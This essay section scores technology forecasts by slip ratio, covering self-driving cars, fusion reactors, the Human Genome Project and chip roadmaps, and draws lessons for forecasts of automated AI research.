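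These ratios do not support a general law. The FORTRAN team was less than two years late with a tool it had already designed, while the chess forecast was thirty years late, and Simon and Newell were extrapolating from programs that could play only rudimentary chess. People also retell these forecasts because they failed memorably, so they may not be representative.

Simon's best-known remark about programmers is hard to score as a forecast. Mithas, Kude and Whitaker (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and IT Professionals*, present it as a prediction that the occupation would be extinct by 1985. In the passage they quote, from an essay of 1960, Simon was dismissing the idea that programmers would become a powerful elite in the automated company. He thought it "far more likely" that the occupation would become extinct, because computers would increasingly program themselves. He was comparing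 two outcomes and may have thought both improbable. The date comes from the essay's subject, the corporation of 1985. Simon did know the technology first-hand, since his Heuristic Compiler of 1961 was an early attempt at automatic programming.

Neither outcome had happened by 1985. Since then, something closer to Simon's forecast has happened to one narrow part of the occupation. US statistics distinguish computer programmers, who write code to somebody else's design, from software developers, who also work out what to build. According to the essay *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), there were about 700,000 of each in 2000. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. A different count put programmers at 121,200 in 2024, the lowest since 1980.

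Automation is only one possible cause of that decline. Mithas and his co-authors link it to offshoring, because work that a company can specify exactly is also easy to send abroad. The figures end in 2024, so they miss most of the recent growth in AI coding.

Simon did better in the rest of the 1960 essay. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) argues that its predictions held up remarkably well. Simon had expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and moving over rough ground. He reached these conclusions by asking which tasks suit people and which suit machines, which didn't require knowing when any particular machine would arrive.

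### Translating a specification and choosing one

People have kept predicting the end of programming. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* describes a 1981 British program called The Last One, whose creator meant it to be the last program a human would need to write, and a 1987 Israeli newspaper headline that called programming a profession with no future. According to the essay, these predictions failed because each new tool took over a chore but left people to decide what the program should do. This explanation fits FORTRAN well. However, the essay collects failed predictions, and nearly all the tools it covers needed a person to tell them exactly what to produce.

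The FORTRAN compiler could rearrange a calculation so thoroughly that its builders sometimes suspected a mistake, but the compiled program still had to compute what the programmer had written. A coding agent may receive a vague request such as "make the sign-up page less confusing". It has to decide what counts as less confusing, and it may propose a different page altogether. Making such decisions is part of the work that moved to software developers as the narrower job shrank.

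This weakens the argument that cheaper code always creates more work for people. In the earlier example, the time per program fell from 40 days to 10, and a sixfold rise in demand more than made up for it. If an agent that also helps to choose the design cuts human time to a tenth of a day, demand has to rise 400-fold to keep the same number of people busy, and if the agent needs no human time at all, no rise in demand will create work for them.

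Choosing which experiments to run in an AI laboratory is like choosing a specification for a program. People still make most of these choices for OpenAI's research intern, as they did for FORTRAN, but OpenAI originally intended the researcher planned for March 2028 to run projects by itself. FORTRAN's history is a good reason to suspect that the plan for such a system is incomplete, but it offers almost no evidence about what would happen to the research staff if the system worked.

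## How did self-driving companies' forecasts turn out?

In September 2012, Governor Jerry Brown of California visited Google's headquarters to sign a law letting companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person at the wheel. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said there that "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). Google's project later became Waymo, which first opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. If we allow Brin five years, his slip ratio is 1.6, about the same as that of the students who forecast when they would submit their theses.

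Compilers only saved programmers time, but self-driving car companies set out to remove the driver altogether. Their record is therefore a closer comparison for the AI laboratories' plans to build a researcher that works alone. They also made dozens of dated statements to investors and customers.

### Five forecasts from four companies

*Google And Fiat Have a Plan to Make Self-Driving Cars Totally Uncool* (Korosec, 2016) reported that Google wanted to commercialise self-driving cars by 2020. The company roughly met that target, if a small suburban service counts. It did worse on a shorter-term plan. In late 2017, SupplyChainBrain reported that Waymo was planning to launch a commercial driverless service around Phoenix within a few months, but the general public couldn't use one for almost three years.

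General Motors (GM), which owned the self-driving company Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it planned to launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). GM's president, Dan Ammann, said this would happen "if we continue on the current rate of change". He also said that when the company took the driver out would depend on safety, as Vanian (2017) reported. In July 2019 Ammann, who by then ran Cruise, admitted that it would miss the date, according to Axios' *GM's Cruise* (2019). He told the Los Angeles Times (2019) the same day that he saw "a clear line of sight" to approval and a launch in San Francisco.

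In August 2016, Ford announced that within five years it would have passengers riding in a car with no steering wheel or pedals (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). In October 2022, Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, which closed. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were "a long way off" (Fortune, 2022).

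In March 2018, Waymo announced that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar electric cars to its fleet "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips on a typical day (Waymo, 2018). Jaguar Land Rover (2018) gave the schedule as the first two years of production. The cars were to join the fleet from 2020 (Fortune, 2018), so the deadline was about 2022. In May 2018, Waymo also ordered up to 62,000 minivans (Korosec, 2018). Taken literally, "up to" sets only a maximum, so a single car would have satisfied either plan. In October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all kinds and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026).

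| Date | Forecast | Source | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google: people can "experience" self-driving cars | Mountain View Voice | September 2017 | Public driverless rides from October 2020 | 1.6 |
| May 2016 | Google: self-driving cars on the market | Korosec | 2020 | Public driverless rides from October 2020 | About 1 |
| August 2016 | Ford: car without wheel or pedals in ride-hailing | Durbin | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 | None |
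| November 2017 | GM: large-scale use "in the most complex environments" | SupplyChainBrain | 2019 | Limited service, closed in 2024 | None |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars | Waymo | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all kinds | At least 1.8 |

Ford and GM gave up, so no final slip ratio can be calculated for their forecasts. Anyone adjusting a company's date for lateness also needs to allow for the chance that the company never delivers.

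### Elon Musk's moving date

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has made more of these forecasts than anyone else. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In November 2018 he expected full self-driving the following year, and every year from 2019 to 2023 he predicted some version of it by the end of the year. The FORTRAN team had likewise kept telling customers that its compiler was six months away.

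| Date | Musk's forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Unfinished | At least 5.5 |
| April 2019 | Tesla robotaxis "next year" | December 2020 | First rides with no Tesla employee in the car in January 2026 | 4.0 |
| April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | December 2020 | Unfinished; fewer than 2,000 registered in Texas | At least 4.5 |
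| January 2021 | Car drives itself more reliably than a human | December 2021 | Unfinished; owners must still supervise | At least 6 |
| January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened on time with a safety monitor in each car; first cars without one in January 2026 | 2.4 |
| July 2025 | Service for "probably half the population of the U.S." | December 2025 | Unfinished | At least 3 |
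| January 2026 | Service in a quarter to half of the United States | December 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas, with under a month left | Not yet due |

The ratios for the one-year forecasts are high partly because the deadlines were short. As with FORTRAN, they also depend on which forecast in the series we score. Across the whole series, Musk set a later date after each miss but allowed no more time than before.

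Musk admitted in October 2024 that he tends to be "a little optimistic with time frames". Investors sued Tesla over its statements about autonomy, but a US judge dismissed the case in 2024 after the company's lawyers argued that the statements were only vague corporate optimism.

Some of his forecasts did come true, and they concerned events weeks or months away. In June 2025 he predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home within the month, and one did, covering about 15 miles with nobody inside. Tesla then switched the car back to the ordinary software, which the owner has to supervise.

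### From one good drive to a dependable service

A 15-mile drive is weak evidence about safety. An independent study found that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about one every 246,000 miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A car that crashed once every 1,000 miles, about 250 times as often, would still have a 98.5% chance (0.999^15) of finishing a 15-mile trip without a crash.

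To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than people do, engineers would need it to drive about 740,000 miles without a single crash, because

(1 − 4.06/1,000,000)^740,000 ≈ 0.05.

Showing that it kills fewer people takes far longer, since deaths are much rarer than crashes.

The same arithmetic helps explain how engineers could sincerely predict dates that were years too early. If they double the distance between crashes every year, they need about eight years to get from 1,000 miles to 246,000, but the car already completes almost every short trip in the first year. GM based its confidence on what it called "exponential levels of improvement" over the previous 18 months. Even if that pace had continued, GM would have had to know how many more doublings the car needed to predict the date correctly.

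In May 2017, Musk estimated that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. He understood that this required a very reliable car, since he said in the same answer that people shouldn't be comfortable sleeping in one that crashes one time in a thousand.

**Rare events.** Most of the remaining failures come from situations that test drivers seldom meet, and expanding to new cities brings more of these situations. Waymo's cars were in 15 US cities by August 2026 and kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

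*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks's yearly review of technology forecasts, describes how a power cut in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's service in December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that this was safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Their requests came in faster than the staff could answer, so waiting cars blocked junctions and Waymo paused the service. Tests of a single car would probably have missed this failure, because remote help that is adequate for scattered problems can fail when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once.

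**Remote human help.** In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff instruct cars that can't work out how to proceed, and gig workers go out to close doors left open. Brooks once stood in front of a Waymo on his street because it kept trying to squeeze past a lorry with a long, overhanging load. After three attempts the car stopped and turned round, and he infers that a remote worker had told it to.

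Human help makes a driverless taxi service possible sooner, but it costs money, and the companies don't publish how often their cars need it. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis become profitable. OpenAI's research agents also often need human help with longer tasks. A laboratory can still benefit from such an agent, but it has to keep people available to help.

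**Regulation.** The need for regulators' approval is a poor explanation for most of the missed dates, although Musk often made his forecasts subject to it and permits do affect where companies can operate. When Ford gave up, Farley blamed technology, saying the industry still needed breakthroughs in cheap, reliable sensors, in software that could run on an electric car's limited computing power, and in neural networks, according to The Robot Report. Tesla opened its Austin service with human monitors in the cars, and its official position is that full autonomy requires both regulatory approval and reliability far beyond a human driver's. Regulators cause part of the delay, but often because the cars aren't dependable yet.

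An AI laboratory can tolerate more failures than a taxi company can. If a coding agent breaks an experiment, a researcher can usually delete the result and run it again. Laboratories can therefore use unreliable agents years earlier than a taxi company could use unreliable cars. This is a reason to expect shorter delays for milestones such as AI writing a given share of the code. The advantage shrinks when AI does research without people, because nobody is there to notice a broken experiment.

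### What "self-driving" came to mean

In January 2016 Musk said that within two years an owner would be able to summon a car from across the country, and that it would charge itself on the way. This was close to the usual idea of a self-driving car at the time, which Brooks recalls as a family car that would go wherever people told it, with no driver aboard or operating it remotely. By 2026 most people used the term for a taxi they summon with an app.

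Companies narrowed the milestone by moving from privately owned cars to fleets that a company maintains, limiting the service to mapped areas, and letting remote staff advise the cars. Engineers' standard scale of automation allows for the limits on area, since a Level 4 car needs no human driver within certain places and weather conditions. Level 5 removes those limits. But Brooks argues that a car that needs advice from a remote person falls somewhat short even of Level 4.

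Whether a forecast came true can depend on how its terms are defined. At the 2012 signing, Brin also predicted that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. Waymo met this forecast about two years early if a taxi ride counts, which gives a slip ratio of 0.8. If customers must be able to buy a car that needs no driver, the forecast has not yet come true and its slip ratio is at least 1.4.

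Companies had good reasons to build the narrower product. A taxi operator can clean the sensors every night and keep its cars off roads they handle badly, and many passengers want a ride more than their own robot car. But a forecaster who predicted the broader product was still wrong, and anyone scoring the forecast should use the definition that applied when it was made. Tesla's Austin launch is a small example. Musk had promised an unsupervised service by June 2025, but the service that opened that month had a supervisor in the passenger seat.

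### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who has built robots at MIT and several companies, published a list of dated technology predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many take a form such as "no earlier than 2028", which means he expects the event in that year or later, if at all.

Brooks's reviews also track other people's forecasts. One chart lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. By January 2026, 18 of them had come due, and in his judgement none had come true. This is better evidence than a few famous failures because he assembled the list years ago and has used the same one since. But he chose which executives to include, and he judges the results himself.

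Readers in 2018 thought Brooks was very pessimistic, but eight years later he concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. For instance, he had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now thinks this forecast is in serious danger of being wrong.

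A "no earlier than" forecast like Brooks's can fail only if the event comes before the stated date, so a sceptic who names distant dates will nearly always be right. His record is therefore good evidence that the executives were too optimistic, but weaker evidence that he could have named the right dates himself.

Critics object more strongly to Brooks's forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks acknowledges that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that. He doesn't count it, because people help the cars remotely and the service is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. In the forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, which calvinfo started, one commenter calls this "rules lawyering" and points out that in 2024 Waymo drove about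 10,000 miles per disengagement, a measure that California makes companies report. Another replies that a disengagement means a return to manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice. In an earlier thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a commenter objects that Brooks's standard is so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could satisfy it.

Brooks is probably right about what most people meant by "driverless" in 2018, but he didn't write the condition about remote help into the prediction. In mid-2026 he relaxed that condition for a different forecast, that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This didn't endanger the forecast, since Waymo was still far from 50 cities. He left the 2032 forecast open, although by the relaxed test Waymo appears to have proved it wrong already. If we count that as a miss, Brooks, the best-known sceptic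 in the field, was too pessimistic about when a first service would appear but roughly right about how slowly it would spread.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes in 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may not reflect the current system's safety.

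Waymo's freeway service is less dependable. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, then paused them nationwide in May 2026 after problems in construction zones. It gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company again stopped freeway rides everywhere. The company said nobody was hurt.

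Waymo's 2018 plan for a million trips a day with 20,000 cars would have required 50 daily trips per car. In late 2026, Waymo provides about 71,000 trips a day with 4,000 cars, or about 18 per car. At that rate, 20,000 cars would provide about 360,000 trips a day, so Waymo could reach its fleet target in 2027 and still be far short of the service it described. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they now drive in California. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) notes that Waymo reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

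Tesla runs a robotaxi service without supervisors in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, though in several it covers only a small part of the area. In the San Francisco Bay Area it still puts a safety driver in every car. By October 2026 its robotaxis had driven 3.3 million unsupervised miles, about 1% of Waymo's total. Human drivers would have had about 13 crashes over that distance at the rate in the independent study, which is too few for a precise comparison yet.

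Tesla's progress suggests that sceptics can misjudge the technology too. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that in the United States only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered, and that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. That was a reasonable guess after ten years of missed dates. Yet by early December Tesla had more robotaxis registered in Texas than Waymo had in November, although a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

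### Who could use a forecast that came true late?

A forecast can be right about a technology's direction but wrong enough about its timing to ruin a company's plan. Ford invested in Argo in 2017, expecting to bring Level 4 cars to market by 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo later grew, but by then Ford had withdrawn from Argo and written off $2.7 billion, as reported in IoT World Today's *Ford, VW End Self-Driving Operations, Argo Closed*.

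Customers also planned on these dates. Brooks believes that many people paid Tesla for its self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis when they weren't using them. In 2019, Musk forecast that Tesla's robotaxis would be on the road the next year. In October 2026, Tesla said owners would be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2027, when a car bought in 2019 will be eight years old.

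The harm from a delay depends on how quickly the preparation loses its value. Suppose a city builds pick-up bays for driverless taxis in 2020 and they last ten years. If the taxis arrive in 2026, the city has wasted six of those ten years. If it instead spends the money on a team that writes rules for test cars, it benefits from the first year. California's 2012 law was useful in this way because it dealt with testing that companies were already doing and didn't depend on Brin's five-year forecast.

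Ignoring the forecasts would also have been a mistake. If a city had concluded from Argo's closure in 2022 that driverless taxis were never coming, it would have had no plan for when hundreds of them stopped at traffic lights that had lost power three years later.

AI laboratories and governments face the same choice about how to prepare. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028. A safety team that builds monitoring tools for it can also use them on the agents that laboratories already run, so the team loses little if OpenAI misses that date. But a laboratory that stops training junior researchers because it trusts the date could lack experienced ones in 2033.

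## Why did fusion forecasts slip when genome and chip forecasts held?

Driverless taxis arrived late, and there are still no fusion power plants. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, which is how the Sun shines. On Earth, engineers usually have to heat forms of hydrogen to more than 100 million degrees and hold the resulting plasma, a gas of charged particles, together long enough for nuclei to fuse. A tokamak holds the plasma with magnets around a ring-shaped chamber, while other machines use lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel.

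A fusion forecast can refer to energy gain, net electricity or commercial supply, which may be decades apart. Scientific energy gain (Q) is the energy fusion releases divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. In December 2022, the US National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a pellet that released 3.15 megajoules, so Q was about 1.5. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. A plant produces net electricity when it generates more electricity than it consumes. No experiment had done this as of September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026). Commercial supply also requires the plant to run reliably and sell its power at a price customers will pay.

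Even a large Q doesn't guarantee net electricity. ITER, a tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France, aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. It may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). ITER will have no generators, but a steam turbine that converted 40% of its fusion heat into electricity would produce only 200 megawatts.

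### Four fusion forecasts

The partners in the ITER fusion reactor founded the ITER Organization in 2006. They expected first plasma, the machine's first run, in 2016 according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, or in 2018 according to World Nuclear News and NEI Magazine. In July 2010 ITER's governing council moved the date to November 2019, and in June 2016 it moved it to December 2025. The current plan, from 2024, is to start operating in 2034. The last three dates were each nine to ten years away when they were announced, so the expected wait was about as long in 2024 as in 2010.

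The date set in 2016 for ITER's first plasma was a best case. Fusion Power Associates' *2025 Earliest Date for ITER Operation, Panel Says* (2016) reported that an independent panel had called 2025 the "earliest possible technically achievable date", which left almost no chance of finishing sooner. The ITER Council's announcement, *It's now official* (2016), called the schedule "challenging but technically achievable" and gave December 2025 as the date of first plasma. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have mistaken the best case for the expected date.

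ITER's managers blame the delay on the pandemic, faulty components and planning that was "too optimistic", according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). They had acknowledged publicly since October 2020 that they couldn't meet the 2025 date, but they didn't propose a full replacement for almost four years, so the official schedule in that period was one they no longer believed.

The size of the slip depends on the milestone. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, at less than 1% of full current. The 2034 start involves a more complete machine and leads straight into 27 months of research. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs for its main goal, moved only from 2035 to 2039. Measured from 2016, first operation is taking about 1.9 times as long as planned, and the start of deuterium-tritium operation about 1.2 times.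 But NEI Magazine gives 2026 as the original date for deuterium-tritium operation, so the 2016 plan already included a nine-year delay.

In November 2026, ITER's crew installed the seventh of the nine modules that form the tokamak's ring, about six months ahead of the project's latest schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The managers expect to install the last one by early spring 2027. They then have to weld the ring into a single sealed chamber, and their experience of lifting modules does little to help them predict how long that will take.

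Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory finished building the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in March 2009 and planned to achieve ignition, meaning more fusion energy released than the lasers delivered (Q above 1), by the end of September 2012. Computer simulations had suggested that the plan would work, but real fuel pellets compressed less evenly than simulated ones. The team achieved ignition in December 2022, 165 months after finishing construction instead of the planned 42, a slip ratio of 3.9. In August 2026, NIF was still the only machine to have reached a Q above 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*).

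Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinoff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC. In September 2021, after a prototype magnet had worked, the company aimed to complete the machine in 2025. In August 2026, its chief executive described SPARC as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*), and the company expected to start operating it within months. A percentage like this is weak evidence about the date, because the last part of a project often includes testing, which can take a long time. Debugging FORTRAN, for example, took most of a year.

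SPARC's slip ratio is at least 1.2 so far, the smallest in this group. Shankland, who works for CFS, argues that experts' main doubt was whether anyone could build the magnets, and the company has now tested 13 production magnets that perform almost identically. CFS also relies on simulations, as NIF's researchers did, but tokamak simulations can draw on decades of data from similar machines. SPARC will start with low-power pulses and work up to a Q above 1, so its first pulses won't show whether the energy forecast was right.

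Helion Energy, a startup backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, plans to draw electricity directly from an expanding plasma instead of making steam. In 2021 it expected its prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. In 2026 Helion changed this goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion" (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). A machine that consumed a thousand units of electricity and recovered one from fusion would meet the new goal. Helion said it made the change because "net electricity" was poorly defined and had caused confusion, but the term is common in the industry and has a fairly clear meaning.

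In 2023 Helion also signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first power plant, Orion, by 2028. A Helion executive said the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and "begin operations" by the end of that year. Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying any electricity, and both companies declined to comment. The same executive ruled out reaching the full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion's new date for full power is the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Helion had always allowed time to ramp up after the start, so full power has slipped by less than two years.

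Two physicists have raised doubts about Helion's method itself. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's nuclei probably wouldn't stay much hotter than its electrons, although Helion's design assumes they would. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily check this reply because Helion publishes less of its research than its competitors do.

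| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER: first plasma | 2006 | 2016 or 2018 | Now planned for 2034 | At least 1.7; 2.3 to 2.8 if the new date holds |
| NIF: ignition | March 2009 | September 2012 | Reached in December 2022 | 3.9 |
| CFS: SPARC complete | September 2021 | 2025 | Under construction at last report | At least 1.2 |
| Helion: net electricity from Polaris | 2021 | 2024 | Not reached; goal replaced | At least 1.6 |
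| Helion: electricity for Microsoft | 2023 | 2028 | Full power expected by end of 2030 | Not yet due |

### When a forecast depends on money

Fusion researchers can reasonably answer jokes about their dates by pointing out that governments never funded the programme those dates assumed. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion in which the date of a demonstration power plant depended on the level of spending. The planners expected the plant to run in about 1990 with the largest budget they thought they could use well, and in about 2005 with moderate budget growth. If the budget stayed roughly level, they thought the country might never build one. Actual spending, adjusted for inflation, later fell below even that level.

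So it is unfair to count 1990 as a miss. The forecast was conditional, meaning it predicted what would happen if something else happened first, and that condition failed. Such forecasts are usually scored only when the condition is met. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of success with full funding gets a Brier score if the funding comes and no score if it doesn't.

The 1976 plan was more accurate than its reputation suggests in the one funding scenario we can partly check. The planners expected that a level budget would produce no power plant. The country spent about that much or less, and no power plant exists. This is weak evidence of skill, because almost any sceptic would have predicted the same.

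People who plan around a conditional forecast need a second number, the chance that the condition will hold. Suppose success has an 80% chance with full funding and a 5% chance without it, and full funding itself has a 20% chance. The overall chance of success is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

An electricity company that planned around the 80% would be badly wrong even if the engineers had judged their own work perfectly. Scoring both numbers also discourages forecasters from protecting themselves with conditions they know won't be met. A high conditional probability doesn't prove that money causes success, since governments may fully fund a project only after it has started to go well.

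Lack of money is a poor explanation for the later misses. The US government paid about $3.5 billion for NIF, and the machine worked as a laser for years before the pellets ignited. ITER's estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010, and the 2024 delay added another €5 billion. Politics caused some of its early delay, including an 18-month dispute about where to build it, but cracked cooling pipes and late components also held it up. Private investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion startups in the first eight months of 2026, and CFS alone has raised $4 billion in total, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). CFS now expects its first power plant to supply the grid in the early 2030s. If it misses that date, lack of money will be a less plausible explanation than it was for the planners of 1976.

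Forecasters have to write down beforehand any condition their forecast depends on. Heatmap News judges that Helion's 2030 date depends heavily on growing government support, and the company wants Congress to extend a tax credit for manufacturers. If Congress extends the credit for one year and Orion is late, Helion could say the support was too small, and nobody could show otherwise. A usable condition would state the size of the credit and the deadline for passing it. Forecasts about AI have the same weakness when they depend on laboratories getting "enough" computing power.

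### The genome and the chip roadmap

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to sequence human DNA, began in October 1990 with a 15-year plan and a budget of about $3 billion. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, more than two years early and slightly under budget. Its slip ratio, the actual duration divided by the planned duration, was 0.83.

The Human Genome Project's planners intended to spend the early years mapping the genome and developing cheaper methods, and to do most of the sequencing at the end. After eight years, its laboratories had finished less than a tenth of the sequence. For most of its life, the project would have looked late to anyone who extrapolated in a straight line. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome faster, and the public project sped up. That year its leaders brought their target date forward to 2003,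 and they met it.

The genome project's leaders also had a practical definition of "complete". They declared success without about 8% of the genome, which consists largely of repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't read. Another group of scientists published those stretches in 2022. By that stricter standard, the genome took over 31 years and the slip ratio is 2.1. The leaders' definition was sensible, since the finished part contained nearly all the known genes, but the project was on time partly because of it.

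Chip makers kept to their forecasts for longer. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades. From the 1990s, companies jointly published roadmaps that listed what each generation of chips would require and when. The 1994 US roadmap forecast features of 180 nanometres in 2001 and 130 nanometres in 2004. Intel shipped chips with these features in 1999 and 2001, two and three years early, which gives slip ratios of about 0.7.

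The chip industry's forecasts came true partly because companies acted on them. A company that made lenses or chemicals could read in the industry's roadmap what its customers would need in six years, and any chip maker that fell behind the schedule expected to lose sales. This didn't work for every forecast. The 2001 international roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but they overheated well below that speed, so designers put several processors on one chip instead.

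Intel also missed its own dates for the process it called 10-nanometre. It had planned to start production around 2015 or 2016, but in July 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017, and it didn't ship these chips in large numbers until mid-2019. Even the revised forecast had a slip ratio of about 1.6. Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual two times, while also introducing new materials and a more complicated way of printing patterns. A problem with any one of these changes could hold up the rest. Its Taiwanese rival TSMC shipped chips of similar density in 2018, so the industry's trend continued even though Intel, its most experienced company, fell behind.

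### What AI research has in common with each

Four features seem to distinguish the genome and chip forecasts from the fusion ones: a measurable trend, many repeated units, known physics, and suppliers who worked to a common plan. But such features are easy to find after learning which projects succeeded. A proper test would classify projects before looking at their outcomes. Databases of past costs and schedules might make this possible.

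Fusion forecasts slipped even though the field had a measurable trend. Physicists track the "triple product", which multiplies a plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its energy. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best value doubled roughly every two years, as fast as Moore's law. Then progress nearly stopped, largely because the next big improvement in tokamaks required building ITER, a much larger machine. Fusion researchers had no product to sell to fund the next machine, whereas chip makers could pay for each new generation by selling the previous one.

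AI research has measurable trends too, including the time horizon and the error rates that laboratories predict from smaller training runs. AI companies also sell products, though they depend heavily on investors as well. The greater uncertainty is what time horizon an AI needs to run a research project alone. Nobody knows, whereas managers of the genome project always knew how much work remained because the genome had about three billion letters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every six months. If an AI only needs to handle month-long tasks of 160 working hours, it will reach that point in 1.7 years. If it needs to handle year-long tasks of 2,000 hours, it will take 3.5 years. If choosing good research questions is a separate skill, the trend can't be used to predict a date.

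Repetition helps because people learn from each unit and can measure their pace. Genome laboratories read millions of short fragments in much the same way. Even ITER has become predictable in its repeated work, and its managers credit experience with earlier modules for the faster pace of later ones. AI coding agents also do thousands of similar tasks a day, and little is lost when they fail. Both are reasons to expect smaller slips for milestones such as the share of code that AI writes. Training a new leading model is closer to building a large machine, since it takes months and costs too much to repeat casually. A system that runs a whole laboratory's research would be the first of its kind, as ITER is.

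**Known physics** is the hardest of the four to apply. When the genome project began, biologists could already read DNA and mainly needed to do it more cheaply. Fusion scientists also knew the basic laws, and knew from the Sun that fusion works, but NIF's researchers still couldn't predict how a particular pellet would behave. Similarly, we know from human researchers that a physical system can do research, but not when a laboratory will build one. No accepted theory predicts which abilities a given amount of AI training will produce, so an ability may appear earlier or later than expected.

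AI laboratories order chips and data centres years ahead from coordinated suppliers that are used to long schedules. But they have no common plan for their research. They compete, keep many of their methods secret and define automated research differently. A chip roadmap is therefore a much better comparison for a forecast of a laboratory's computing power in 2028 than for a forecast of what its AI will be able to do with that power.

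Competition also affects who should worry about a missed date. Intel's customers lost years when its 10-nanometre process was late, but people who only wanted denser chips could buy them from TSMC's customers. Similarly, an AI company's investors need to know when that company will automate its research, while a government preparing rules needs to know when the first laboratory will do so. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 date, another company may still automate its research by then.

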